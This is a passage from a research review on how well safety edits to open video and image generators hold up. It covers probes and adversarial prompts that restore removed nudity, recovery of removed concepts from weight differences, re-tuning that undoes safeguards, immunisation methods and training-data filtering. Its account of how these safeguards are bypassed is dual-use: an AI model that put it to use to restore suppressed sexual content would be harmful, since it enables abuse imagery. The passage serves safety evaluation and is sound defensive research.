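The opposite error, in which PROBE misses most of what a model retains, is easier to demonstrate. With SAFREE, CogVideoX-2B kept its full ability to generate the ten objects, yet the probe raised recognition only from 15% to 20%, compared with 56% for the original model. The 12% on CogVideoX-5B is therefore not good evidence that T2VUnlearning destroyed the concept in that model. Xie and colleagues accept that a failed probe doesn't prove complete removal.

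The size of the recovery is also uncertain. The published nudity rates are consistent with tests of 100 clips each. If nudity tends to appear either throughout a clip or not at all, a rate of 20% or 29% from 100 clips has a margin of error of eight or nine points. On CogVideoX-2B, the result also depended heavily on where the search started. One of three starting points gave the published 29%, while the other two gave 21% and 19%, which is almost no recovery. Changing other settings gave results between 22% and 29%, so the published figure is the highest reported.

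Xie and colleagues also don't report what the learned input does to an unedited model, where it may well increase nudity too. With negative prompts on CogVideoX-5B, the nudity rate after the probe was six points higher than the original model's rate under plain prompts, so the probe seems to do more than undo the safeguard.

Liao and colleagues, who developed CleanVideo, make that comparison for CogVideoX-2B. They ran a learned-input attack on 100 prompts, which they chose because the original model responded to them with a lot of nudity. The attack produced unsafe videos for 61% of the prompts on the unedited model, 47% with SAFREE, 33% with T2VUnlearning and 28% with CleanVideo. The two trained safeguards, T2VUnlearning and CleanVideo, roughly halved the attack's success rate, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

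### Where people and detectors disagree

Xie and colleagues also had people judge some of the videos without knowing which version of the model had made them. The paper describes yes-or-no judgments, but some average scores exceed 1, so the raters must have used a different scale. A higher score means the concept was easier to recognise.

| Test | Original | After removal | After the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
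| Nudity, SAFREE, Wan 2.2 | 1.25 | 0.70 | 1.27 |
| Objects, SAFREE, CogVideoX-2B | 1.34 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Objects, T2VUnlearning, CogVideoX-2B | 1.34 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Faces, T2VUnlearning, CogVideoX-2B | 1.45 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Faces, T2VUnlearning, CogVideoX-5B | 1.45 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

In the first row, human raters saw a full return of nudity, while the detector found only a rise from 46% to 52%. For objects and faces under T2VUnlearning, raters found the concept harder to recognise after the probe, although the automatic scores mostly went up. The raters also didn't agree with each other very well, scoring 0.34 for objects and between 0.21 and 0.46 for faces on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

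Xie and colleagues attribute the mismatch to known differences between automatic scores and human judgment. A simpler explanation is that the probe sometimes finds inputs that change a classifier's result without bringing back anything a viewer would recognise. If so, there is no good evidence that T2VUnlearning leaves recoverable faces in CogVideoX, and the evidence for objects is weak.

On CogVideoX-2B with T2VUnlearning, the probe raised nudity detections from 1,435 to 2,274 across the eight body parts that the paper lists, but about three-fifths of the increase came from armpits, bellies and feet. Detections of exposed female breasts rose from 377 to 615, a substantial return towards the original 1,003, while detections of female genitalia stayed at 48.

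On CogVideoX-5B, the overall rate rose only from 11% to 12%, but detections of female genitalia rose from 6 to 33, compared with 53 in the original model. These are small numbers of frames, perhaps from a few clips, but a developer who looked only at the overall rate would miss the increase.

The evidence that models keep some ability to generate removed content after T2VUnlearning is therefore strongest for nudity. The detector found that some nudity returned in all four models, and Liao and colleagues found more with a separate attack.

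### Do removed concepts return in later frames?

A video model's attention layers let each frame use information from the others. If removal leaves a trace of the concept in one frame, that trace may spread and become visible later in the clip. Xie and colleagues call this temporal re-emergence. They describe three forms, in which the concept is absent at first and then appears, peaks in the middle, or builds up steadily.

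Their data fit flickering better than steady growth. For parachutes under negative prompts and SAFREE, the detector's score jumped around from frame to frame. After the probe, it peaked at frames such as the third, ninth and eleventh of 17, and the third is early in the clip. With T2VUnlearning, the score stayed flat and close to zero.

For nudity, Xie and colleagues report a gradual rise across the clip under negative prompts and SAFREE, even without the probe. The rise must be small, because with negative prompts on CogVideoX-2B, the average detection score was about 0.26 and its variance across frames was around 0.0001. A steady climb with that variance would add only 0.03 or 0.04 between the first frame and the last, so the nudity was mostly there throughout.

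Liao and colleagues provide better evidence that removed content can still appear in a few frames. In their tests on CogVideoX-2B, objects removed by T2VUnlearning appeared in 4.4% of frames on average, but 31% of videos contained the object in at least one frame. For CleanVideo, the figures were 1.4% of frames and 10% of videos. The frame and video figures can't come from the same clips and settings, because the unedited model showed the object in 84% of frames but only 73% of videos. The gap after removal is still large enough to matter, since someone who wants a still picture needs only one frame that contains the object.

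### Adversarial prompts

Most users will try different wording rather than compute an input. The usual test for this is Ring-A-Bell, a set of prompts for sexual content that researchers first used against image models. Liao and colleagues ran it on three video models and counted a video as a failure if any frame showed explicit nudity.

| Safeguard | CogVideoX-2B | CogVideoX-5B | HunyuanVideo |
|---|---|---|---|
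| None | 32.7% | 39.9% | 61.6% |
| Negative prompt | 29.7% | 39.7% | 58.4% |
| SAFREE | 14.8% | 15.8% | 55.3% |
| VideoEraser | 9.6% | 13.9% | 34.7% |
| T2VUnlearning | 5.8% | 9.2% | 37.3% |
| CleanVideo | 3.5% | 6.4% | 7.9% |

CleanVideo stays between 3.5% and 7.9%, while training-free methods reach up to 58%. T2VUnlearning does well on the two CogVideoX models and poorly on HunyuanVideo. Ye and colleagues, who developed T2VUnlearning, reported lower rates for it on two of the three models. Their rates were 7.0% and 2.7% on the CogVideoX models and 20.7% on HunyuanVideo. They counted frames rather than videos, which explains some of the difference. Xie and colleagues also counted frames and found 11.4% on CogVideoX-2B.

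Ring-A-Bell is an easier test than its reputation suggests. Liao and colleagues describe its prompts as euphemisms and metaphors meant to get past safeguards, but Ye and colleagues describe them as short, stylised descriptions of explicit artwork. Without any safeguard, CogVideoX-2B showed nudity in 30% of frames for these prompts, compared with 57% for the plain, detailed prompts that Ye and colleagues wrote. The Ring-A-Bell prompts are also fixed, so they aren't tailored to the edit being tested.

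Attacks that adjust the prompt to the edited model have had mixed results. One such attack, which Xie and colleagues compared with PROBE, raised T2VUnlearning's nudity rate on CogVideoX-2B only from 19.6% to 20.5%. Another, which Liao and colleagues tried on their 100 selected prompts, produced unsafe videos for 47% of the prompts with the unedited model, 27% with T2VUnlearning and 22% with CleanVideo. CleanVideo's 22% is about six times its Ring-A-Bell rate on the same model, though the selected prompts were more likely to produce nudity in the first place.

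CleanVideo has the best results here, but it removes nothing from the model. It adds modules and leaves the original weights unchanged, so those weights still contain everything the model learned about nudity, however rarely adversarial prompts produce nudity.

A learned input could spread more easily than a clever prompt, because it is a small file that other people can load. Xie and colleagues learned one against T2VUnlearning on CogVideoX-2B, and it also raised the nudity rate under negative prompts from 43% to 60%. Inputs did not transfer usefully between CogVideoX and Wan. Learning each input took three to ten hours on an H100, and a person with that hardware could instead retrain the weights, which is more direct.

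### An edited model can reveal what its developer removed

The attacks so far assume that the attacker knows which concept to look for. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) showed that an attacker can work out which concept was removed. Its method, TRACER, compares the edited weights with the original ones and identifies which words from a large vocabulary best explain the difference. It takes seconds and generates no images or videos.

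The refusal vector shows why this is possible. With r̂ as the model's direction for the removed concept and λ as the strength of the edit, subtracting the original weight matrix W from the edited one leaves

W̃ − W = −λ·W·r̂·r̂ᵀ

This difference gives a nonzero output only for inputs with a component along r̂. The more precisely an edit targets one concept, the more clearly the difference identifies that concept.

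TRACER identified every object that the researchers had removed with the refusal vector from CogVideoX-5B and the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1, whether they had removed one object or three. TRACER was not given the number of removed objects, and a result counted as correct only if it named all of them and no others. It did almost as well on image models, with up to 20 objects removed at once.

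Deng and colleagues report similar success with VideoEraser, except that accuracy was 90% when they removed three objects from Wan. That result is hard to interpret because VideoEraser, as published, is a steering method, which should leave no difference between the two sets of weights to examine. Deng and colleagues did not test T2VUnlearning or CleanVideo on video.

The leak hardly matters for nudity, since a developer would normally announce that removal. It is more serious for people, because if a developer removed the faces of everyone who had asked for protection, the edited weights might reveal who they were. Deng and colleagues raise this scenario but didn't test faces, because the removal methods they tried also damaged the models' other abilities.

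TRACER needs the original weights, so a developer can block it by only ever releasing the edited version. If the original weights are already public, anyone who wants the removed content can use those, and the edited version mainly adds information about what the developer wanted to hide.

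## How easily does re-tuning undo a safeguard, and can a model resist it?

Re-tuning changes a model's weights or adds new ones in an adapter, whereas adversarial prompts and learned inputs leave the weights unchanged. Anyone who has downloaded an open model can re-tune it. Much re-tuning is ordinary work, such as making MiniMax's H3 faster, but people also do it for abuse. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), by late 2025 modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

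If a developer removes an open model's ability to generate nudity, the safeguard has to survive further training, both by people trying to restore that ability and by people training the model for unrelated purposes. Researchers have tested both cases on image generators and have tried to build image generators that keep their safeguards after re-tuning. There is almost no direct evidence for video models.

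### Recovering an ability or teaching a new one

If a treated model produces nudity again after somebody trains it on sexual pictures, the training may have recovered an ability that the removal had only suppressed, or it may have taught the model something it no longer knew. Recovery should take less training than new learning. A little training could bring back everything the original model had learned about bodies, while new learning is limited to what the new pictures show.

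It's impossible to tell from the result alone which of the two happened, because image generators also learn new things quickly. DreamBooth, for example, can teach a model an unfamiliar face from only a few pictures. *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that perfect resistance to harmful training is very difficult and perhaps impossible. An attacker can teach the model the removed content as a new subject, however thorough the removal was.

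One way to tell whether re-tuning recovers a removed ability or teaches it anew is to run the same training on a model that never had the ability, but this is rarely practical. Another is to re-tune the safeguarded model on pictures that contain none of the removed content. If the content comes back anyway, it must have remained in the model's weights.

### A painter's style in 100 steps

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, tried to restore a removed concept. They used six methods to remove Van Gogh's style from the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained a small adapter on top of each treated model. Each adapter was trained for 100 steps on at most 100 Van Gogh imitations generated by the original model.

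The table gives the erasure rate, the share of pictures in which a classifier did not find the style. For four of the methods, the paper gives the rate after training only as a range.

| Removal method | Before training | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| CeFlune | 99% | 0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 92% | 72.5% |
| ESD | 90% | 1.5–18.5% |
| ConceptPrune | 74.5% | 1.5–18.5% |
| SPM | 53.5% | 1.5–18.5% |
| UCE | 43.5% | 1.5–18.5% |

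CeFlune, the group's own method, had the best score before re-tuning and resisted attacks through prompts and other inputs better than the eight rivals they tested. Its erasure rate still fell to 6.5% after 50 steps of re-tuning. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) had already reported that malicious training could restore concepts in models hardened against adversarial prompts. A good score on adversarial prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist re-tuning.

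A picture counted as a Van Gogh if his name was among the classifier's ten best guesses, so some of the restored pictures may have been poor imitations. Li, Liu and colleagues also don't report how fast a model with no knowledge of Van Gogh would have learned his style from the same pictures. The test therefore shows that the style is easy to restore, but not how much of it the model recovered rather than learned anew.

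AdvUnlearn, from *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024), is the exception, and its score probably reflects where it changes the model more than how thoroughly it removes a concept. Li, Liu and colleagues count six altered modules with 7.09 million parameters, which matches one layer of Stable Diffusion's text encoder. They put their adapters only in the denoising network, so the training may have struggled to undo a change in a different component. Editing the text encoder also leaves the denoising network as able to draw the concept as before.

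Newer designs don't seem to be safer than Stable Diffusion 1.4. FLUX, for example, is an image generator built as a flow-matching transformer, like many video models. When Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-tuned treated versions of FLUX in *Concept Score Relearning*, the average rate of explicit nudity rose from 7.6% to 50.5%.

### Content that returns after harmless training

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unstable Unlearning* that removed concepts can return even when nobody is trying to restore them. In one experiment, they removed 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then trained the model on pictures of other celebrities. In others, they removed either everyday objects or violence, hate, harassment and self-harm, then trained the model on other concepts of the same general kind. The table shows how often the removed content appeared before and after that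 training for four of the seven removal methods they tested.

| Removal method | Celebrities | Objects | Violence, hate, harassment and self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% → 95% | 19% → 99% | 55% → 84% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 32% → 88% |
| MACE | 4% → 39% | 5% → 3% | 28% → 32% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2% → 3% | 65% → 67% |

None of the training pictures showed the removed celebrities, so the model can't have learned their faces from those pictures. This is much clearer evidence of recovery than the Van Gogh test, and it suggests that ESD had mostly suppressed the faces. Removed content sometimes appeared even when the prompt was for something else. One model from which cars had supposedly been removed drew a car when prompted for an airplane.

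Suriyakumar and colleagues offer an explanation, with a proof for a simplified linear model. In that model, a training step brings back some of the removed concept if it overlaps at all with the direction that carries the concept. In the one-dimensional case, let r̂ be that direction, scaled to length 1, and let s be the change that one training step makes to the weights. The part of s along r̂ is ⟨s, r̂⟩, which is zero only if the two are perpendicular. To take invented numbers, if r̂ is (1, 0) and s is (0.1, 0.9), each step moves the model by 0.1 along the removed direction, although most of the step serves another purpose.

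The overlap is probably larger when the new pictures resemble the removed content, as one celebrity's face resembles another's, so the experiments don't show that training on landscapes would bring back a face. For nudity, the worrying case is training on clothed people, which is what a film studio would most likely do.

UCE barely changed under this training. It calculates its edit directly, without any training, and redirects the words for a concept to something more general, so that a celebrity's name comes to mean "a person". That works best when a concept is tied closely to particular words. UCE did little against violence, hate, harassment and self-harm even before any re-tuning, when 65% of that content remained. In the Van Gogh test, deliberate training undid the edit.

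UCE also seems to remove very little from newer models. When Li, Liu and colleagues applied it to Stable Diffusion 3, which is a transformer, 49.5% of the pictures were free of nudity, compared with 52.5% for the untouched model. *FADE* removes many concepts from Wan by combining adapters with a weight edit that follows UCE's recipe. Without the adapters, the edit leaves the targeted concepts largely visible in the videos. So although UCE survives harmless training best on older image models, it may have little to offer a video developer.

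#### Nudity after harmless training

Li, Gu and colleagues ran a similar test on nudity. They took versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 treated with different methods and trained each for 200 steps on one of two sets of harmless pictures. The next table gives the share of generated pictures with sexual content, averaged over three runs. The untreated model's rate was 36.0%.

| Removal method | Before training | After training on DreamBench++ | After training on DiffusionDB |
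|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGen | 12.0% | 31.5% | 33.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% |
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% |
| LCFDSD, version NG | 7.9% | 22.4% | 24.7% |
| LCFDSD, version LT | 18.3% | 24.7% | 28.3% |

AdvUnlearn did well against deliberate training in the Van Gogh test, but here harmless training brought it most of the way back to the untreated model. The tests differ in the concept and in how much of the model the training could change. Their results suggest that the 72.5% is not a general measure of AdvUnlearn's durability.

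Pan, Gao and colleagues designed LCFDSD to withstand harmful training. Their method, described in *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*, is based on the tendency of neural networks to lose old abilities when they learn new ones. It separates harmful from harmless pictures inside the model to make harmful content harder to relearn. In Li, Gu and colleagues' test, it was hardly more durable than ESD and damaged ordinary pictures far more. The NG version scored 47.2 on FID, a measure of how far generated pictures are from real ones, compared with 16.9 for the untreated model.

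Training on DiffusionDB brought back more nudity than training on DreamBench++ with every method. People made DiffusionDB's pictures with Stable Diffusion, so training on them may pull a treated model back towards the original, even if none of the pictures are sexual. The increase was smaller when measured with a second detector. After training on DiffusionDB, SafeGen's nudity rate was 72% of the untreated model's by the second detector and 93% by the first. For ESD, the figures were 44% and 61%.

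Other researchers have found the same weakness. *SPQR* (2025), a test suite for image models, covers ordinary training, adaptation to other languages and specialisation in a particular field. It reports that harmless training can weaken safeguards while making the model more useful, so a user would have no reason to suspect a problem. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that re-tuning also reversed the effects of the leading removal methods that work by fine-tuning.

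### The missing test on video

Nobody seems to have published a re-tuning test on a video model from which a developer had removed a concept. The robustness tests in *FADE* and in Chen and Feng's work use hostile prompts instead. The central question about safety fine-tuning for open video models, how easily re-tuning undoes it, can therefore be answered only by analogy.

The analogy is closest for T2VUnlearning, which adapts ESD. ESD lost most of its effect in the Van Gogh, celebrity and object tests, and a good part of it in the nudity test. None of T2VUnlearning's additions to ESD were meant to make the removal survive later training, so it would be surprising if the removal lasted.

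People also have a practical reason to re-tune such a model. When Chen and Feng tested T2VUnlearning on CogVideoX with adversarial prompts, nudity appeared in only 2% of videos, but a person remained in just 9.5% of the frames that had originally shown one. A studio that downloaded such a model would want to train it on footage of people, which is the kind of harmless training most likely to overlap with nudity.

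The lack of tests may partly reflect a lack of safeguards to test. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) checked developers' technical reports for several safety techniques and found none mentioned for Stable Video Diffusion or LTX-Video.

### Immunisation as a contest

Ordinary concept removal asks how a model behaves on the day of release. Immunisation asks how it would behave after somebody had re-tuned it. The developer simulates an attacker who trains the model on harmful content, then changes the model so that this training works badly. In general form, the developer looks for weights θ that achieve

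min over θ of { max over φ of A(θ + φ) + λ·D(θ) }

Here φ is the change the attacker makes to the weights, for example with an adapter, and A measures how well the re-tuned model, θ + φ, produces the harmful content. The attacker picks φ to maximize A, and the developer picks θ to keep that maximum low. D measures the damage to ordinary use, and λ sets how much weight the developer gives that damage.

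In an invented example with λ = 1, one candidate model scores 0 for harmful content at release but 80 after re-tuning, with damage of 5. A second scores 10 at release and 30 after re-tuning, with damage of 20. Ordinary removal would favour the first model, which looks perfectly safe at release. Immunisation favours the second because its score after re-tuning plus its damage gives a lower total (30 + 20 = 50, compared with 80 + 5 = 85).

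No computer can search every possible φ, so the software alternates between two steps. It trains the simulated attacker for a while, then changes the released weights in a way that would have made that training less effective, and repeats. IMMA, an early method for image generators, applies this to a model from which the developer has already removed the concept. MIMA extends the idea to several concepts at once, and CLAMP is designed to keep the protection working over thousands of training steps.

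The "max" in the formula covers every possible attack, but the software simulates only a few. The strongest of those can't be stronger than the strongest possible attack, so the developer's estimate of the protection will tend to be too high.

#### ResAlign

Li, Gu and colleagues used a related method, ResAlign, to keep harmless training from undoing the safeguard. It adds a penalty for any harmful ability that the model regains during simulated re-tuning. After 200 steps of harmless training, as in the nudity table, ResAlign's rate rose from 0.1% to 1.9% on DreamBench++ and to 6.9% on DiffusionDB. The best of the other methods reached 10.4% and 22.1%. ResAlign's rate stayed low for up to 500 steps, although the simulated runs lasted only 5 to 30 steps.

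Most of ResAlign's improvement came from varying the simulated training. Without any of ResAlign's additions, the rate after training on DreamBench++ was 22.7%. The penalty alone brought it to 18.3%, varying the simulated data brought it to 3.2%, and varying the training settings as well brought it to 1.9%. ResAlign also worked on SDXL, a larger image generator, where the rate after harmless training was at most 5.9%.

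Deliberate attacks are harder to resist. When the researchers mixed sexual pictures into the training data, ResAlign's rate rose with their proportion but stayed well below the other methods' rates. Most of those rates were close to the untreated model's once a fifth of the data was sexual. No other group seems to have tested ResAlign yet.

### GIFT

Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, tried to immunise Stable Diffusion 1.5 without simulating any particular attack. GIFT alternates between two kinds of training step. One trains the model on harmless pictures in the usual way, to preserve its quality. The other uses harmful pictures and minimises

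L = −‖ e(xₜ, t, c) − ε ‖² + β·Σⱼ ‖ zⱼ − nⱼ ‖²

The first term is the ordinary diffusion loss with a minus sign, so the model gets worse at denoising harmful pictures. The second term, weighted by β, pushes the model's internal states for harmful content towards noise. Here zⱼ is the internal state at layer j, and nⱼ is random noise with the same average and spread.

The second term is there because a model can produce bad pictures while its inner layers still hold plenty of information about the content. The output is computed from those layers, so it can contain much less information about the input than they do, but not more. Making only the output worse could therefore leave information for a later attacker to recover.

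To test protection against explicit content, Abdalla and colleagues divided 40 pornographic pictures between the defender and the attacker. They re-tuned the protected models and examined the results after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps. The model treated with ESD soon produced explicit pictures again. IMMA prevented this but also made the model bad at learning harmless subjects. The model treated with GIFT still produced noisy or failed pictures for explicit prompts after 2,500 steps, and it could learn harmless subjects.

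That result is far better than the 100 steps it took to restore a painter's style, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable. The evidence for the 2,500 steps is sample pictures, with no published rates, and the attacker's pictures came from the same collection as the defender's. GIFT also did less well on painters, blocking Van Gogh's style completely only up to about step 600. After that, the model began to reproduce the training pictures, though it couldn't apply the style to a new subject such as a cat.

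Copying without generalising may be an acceptable failure for a painter's style, but it would be more serious for abuse imagery, because a copy of an illegal picture is itself illegal. Abdalla and colleagues immunised each model against only one concept and acknowledge that future attacks may get round the method.

### When the attacker differs from the simulation

In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the real attacker doesn't behave like the simulated one. They tested IMMA and MIMA on Stable Diffusion 1.4, CONDNUM on an image classifier, and CLAMP on both, but did not test GIFT or ResAlign. The image-generation tests used the styles of five artists, including Van Gogh and Thomas Kinkade, as stand-ins for harmful content.

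Their score compares two re-tuned models:

protection = 100 × (U₀ − U₁) / U₀

U₀ is how closely an unimmunised model's pictures match the artist's style after re-tuning, and U₁ is the same measure for the immunised model. If U₀ is 0.60 and U₁ is 0.48, the protection score is 20. Zero means that immunisation made no difference, and a negative score means that the immunised model learned the style better.

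The researchers varied the attacker's data, the training settings and the starting weights. To vary the starting weights, the attacker altered the downloaded weights before training without changing the model's output. The table gives averages of the published scores. The MIMA averages cover four groups of artists rather than the five individual artists.

| Attacker | IMMA | CLAMP | MIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
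| Same as in the developers' own tests | 20.0 | 29.5 | 20.8 |
| Different captions | 9.1 | 23.6 | 8.2 |
| Several changes to the data at once | 6.2 | 15.5 | not reported |
| Different training settings | 3.5 | 9.2 | −5.3 |
| Different starting weights | 8.1 | 9.6 | not reported |

Every change weakened the protection on average, and changing the training settings weakened it most. After that change, the model immunised with MIMA learned the styles better than the ordinary model in all four groups. These changes take little effort, and somebody might make them without knowing that the model was immunised.

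CLAMP held up better for the artist Kelly McKernan than the averages suggest, as several changes to the data lowered its score only from 37.2 to 31.9. Some individual scores are also very uncertain, such as CLAMP's score for the illustrator Tyler Edlin under different training settings, which was 6.7 with a standard deviation of 11.9. But both IMMA and CLAMP lost protection for all five artists when the training settings or the starting weights changed, so the overall pattern is hard to explain by chance.

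A score of 20 may still reflect useful protection against the expected attack. Two unrelated pictures usually have some measurable similarity, so a modest difference in the score can be obvious to the eye. In the published samples, the immunised models failed to reproduce the artist's style under the expected attack but recovered it when the attack changed. The strength of IMMA is still unclear, because Abdalla and colleagues found that it reduced a re-tuned model's pictures to pure noise, which is hard to reconcile with a score of about 20.

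The classification tests used four harmless tasks as stand-ins for harmful ones: two on recognising car models, one on dishes and one on flowers. CONDNUM is meant to slow an attacker's training by making the task mathematically harder to learn. On flowers, it lowered the re-tuned classifier's accuracy from 75.2% to 71.2%, but altering the training pictures raised accuracy to 75.9%. CLAMP lowered accuracy on flowers from 42.7% to 33.5%, and altered pictures brought it back to 39.3%. The protection score fell below zero on two of the four tasks for CONDNUM and on one for CLAMP, though CONDNUM kept a score of 26.6 on one of the car tasks.

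Preparing a model for more kinds of attacker has had mixed results. Li, Wang and colleagues immunised a model with IMMA using five captions instead of one, but the average protection against an unexpected caption was 8.8, no better than the 9.1 with one caption. Simulating the attacker's actual training settings didn't restore the protection either. ResAlign gained a great deal from variety, but it varied far more than captions and was tested mainly against harmless training.

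### What would carry over to video?

Training a video model costs more than training an image model, so a video developer has some hope of making re-tuning too expensive. Removing a concept from HunyuanVideo with T2VUnlearning took about two hours, which is the best available guide to the cost of restoring it. Nobody has measured how long restoring it would take, but the image results give no reason to think it takes much more training than removal.

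If immunisation raised the time needed to undo a safeguard from two hours to twenty, it would put off a curious teenager but not a determined hobbyist, who could then share the adapter with everyone else. To prevent that, immunisation would have to add more work than the most motivated capable person is willing to do.

Video training takes more compute, which also burdens the defender, who has to simulate many training runs while the attacker needs only one. Applying ResAlign to Stable Diffusion 1.4 took about an hour on a data-centre processor and up to 56 GB of memory. That model has roughly 1.1 billion parameters, against 14 billion in the larger version of Wan, and a video clip contains far more data than a picture. The developer of a video model would probably have to simulate fewer or shorter attacks, yet the image results suggest that simulating too narrow a range of attacks is the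 main weakness.

Resisting harmless fine-tuning looks like a more realistic goal than resisting a determined attacker. A developer can't predict everything an attacker will try, but can make a fair guess at what studios and hobbyists will do, such as training on their own footage or making the model faster. ResAlign's results suggest that simulating this kind of fine-tuning helps. It would also help prevent a failure that neither the developer nor the user wants, in which a well-meaning user brings back content that the developer had removed. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask who is responsible when this happens, and a developer who had tested for it would be better able to answer.

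Such a test would be fairly easy to run on video. Researchers could remove nudity from Wan with T2VUnlearning, train the edited model on ordinary footage of clothed people, and measure the nudity rate during training. They would need no sexual footage, so any nudity that returned would have to come from the weights.

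## Does leaving harmful material out of the training data work better?

Safety fine-tuning is meant to remove an ability the model already has, and re-tuning can often restore it. Filtering the training data is meant to stop the model from acquiring the ability at all. Researchers have tested filtering on image generators and language models but apparently not on video generators, so the evidence for video is again indirect.

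### How a filter works

A large training set contains billions of pictures and clips, too many for people to check, so the developer runs a classifier that estimates how likely each item is to be harmful, on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer then chooses a threshold and keeps only the items that score below it.

Stability AI set the threshold at 0.1 for the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0. It raised this to 0.98 for most of the extra training that produced version 2.1, according to the model description in Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*. If a beach photo scored 0.3 and two pornographic pictures scored 0.95 and 0.99, the 0.1 threshold would remove all three, while the 0.98 threshold would remove only the one that scored 0.99.

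Any filtering threshold lets some harmful items through and discards some harmless ones, and a lower threshold misses fewer harmful items but discards more harmless ones. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) measured both errors for more than 20 ways of detecting pictures of children. On CC3M, a set of 2.27 million captioned pictures, the most thorough detector found 93.9% of the pictures that showed a child but also flagged 35% of those that showed only adults. Filtering with it removed about 617,000 pictures, or 27.2% of the set, and left in about 9,800 pictures of children. The paper's figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the removed pictures contained no child.

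A better classifier reduces both errors. While developing the one for DALL-E 2, OpenAI set the threshold so that it caught nearly every violent or sexual picture, though it also flagged many harmless ones. People then labelled the flagged pictures, and training the classifier on those labels reduced its false alarms.

The argument for filtering is that if no training clip shows nudity, the model is never directly taught to render it. There is then no suppressed ability for an adversarial prompt to bring back. Anyone who re-tunes the model has to teach it the missing content, which should take more training than recovering a suppressed ability. Filtering helps less if the filter misses a lot of harmful material, or if the model can assemble such content from other things it has learned.

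### Stable Diffusion with and without a filter

Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 1.x on web pictures with little filtering. It filtered adult content out of the training data for 2.0, released in November 2022, but appears to have included it again for SDXL, released in July 2023. In a later revision of their paper, Kamachee and colleagues counted the models that people had built on each version and uploaded to CivitAI. They also give the ratio of sexual to other models, which readers can use to calculate the number of other models.

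| Version | Sexual models | Ratio of sexual to other | Other models (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 75,700 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 27,600 |

Version 1.x has 199 times as many sexual models as 2.x, but it also has 81 times as many models of other kinds, so most of the gap is a difference in popularity. The rest arises because 1.x has 0.49 sexual models for every model of another kind, while 2.x has 0.20, a difference of a factor of 2.45 (81 × 2.45 ≈ 199). If 2.x had the same proportion of sexual models as 1.x, it would have about 460 of them instead of 186.

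Filtering may also be part of the reason 2.0 was unpopular. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who wrote that people abandoned it because it couldn't generate sexual content. If many people left for that reason, the factor of 2.45 understates the filter's effect.

But users had other reasons to avoid 2.0. Fortune (2022) reported that celebrities were also harder to generate with it. Stability AI had replaced the text encoder, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected* called the most relevant change in the release. Many prompts that worked on 1.x stopped working. Some of these changes could have lowered the ratio too, since a model that is bad at generating celebrities is less useful for making sexual pictures of them.

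Version 2.1 makes the comparison even harder to interpret. Stability AI released it within weeks of 2.0, with the much looser threshold, and the 2.x count presumably covers both versions. The makers of sexual models did not return in large numbers after the filter was loosened. Perhaps it still removed too much sexual material for their purposes, or perhaps they had already settled on 1.x, which had thousands of adapters.

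SDXL gives some support to the filtering explanation, because the ratio rose to 0.69 when Stability AI apparently relaxed its filtering. However, the company didn't disclose what SDXL's training data contained, and Kamachee and colleagues accept that architecture and community preferences may have contributed. Filtering probably reduced sexual use, but the comparison can't show by how much. As the 186 models show, some people still built sexual models on the filtered versions.

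### Wan's filter

Alibaba says it filtered Wan's data too. Its technical report, *Wan* (2025), covers this in one sentence, which says that an internal model scored "all training data" for sexual and other inappropriate content. The report gives no threshold or error rates. It says the first round of filtering removed about half of the initial data, but that round also covered blur, overexposure, excessive text, short clips and several other defects. Kamachee and colleagues asked Alibaba for details and received no reply.

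Wan's popularity for sexual content is weak evidence that Wan's training-data filter was not a strong safeguard, because people can train sexual adapters for a capable model whether or not its original data contained nudity. The unmodified model's behaviour is better evidence. When Xie and colleagues gave Wan 2.2 plain prompts for nudity, a detector found it in 67% of frames. Such detectors may count bare bellies and armpits, and Alibaba may have changed the data between versions, but a model with almost no nudity in its training data would be unlikely to score so high.

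Alibaba may have set a loose threshold, or its classifier may have missed a lot of harmful material, so the difference between Wan and Stable Diffusion 2.0 is not necessarily evidence against filtering. It does show that readers learn little from a developer's statement that it filtered its data unless they also know the threshold and the share of harmful material that remained.

### What remains after thorough filtering

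In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) avoided the problems of comparing commercial releases by training the same 1.2-billion-parameter image generator several times, changing only the training pictures. They then gave each version 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones, and used a classifier to check the results for nine kinds of unsafe content, including nudity, violence, weapons and self-harm.

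| Training pictures | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|
| 9.6% unsafe | 26.4% |
| 5% unsafe | 25.5% |
| 1.2% unsafe (the original mix) | 20.6% |
| None unsafe | 16.6% |
| None unsafe according to any of four classifiers | 13.6% |
| None unsafe, real photographs instead of synthetic pictures | 23.1% |
| None unsafe, with a text encoder trained for safety | 9.6% |
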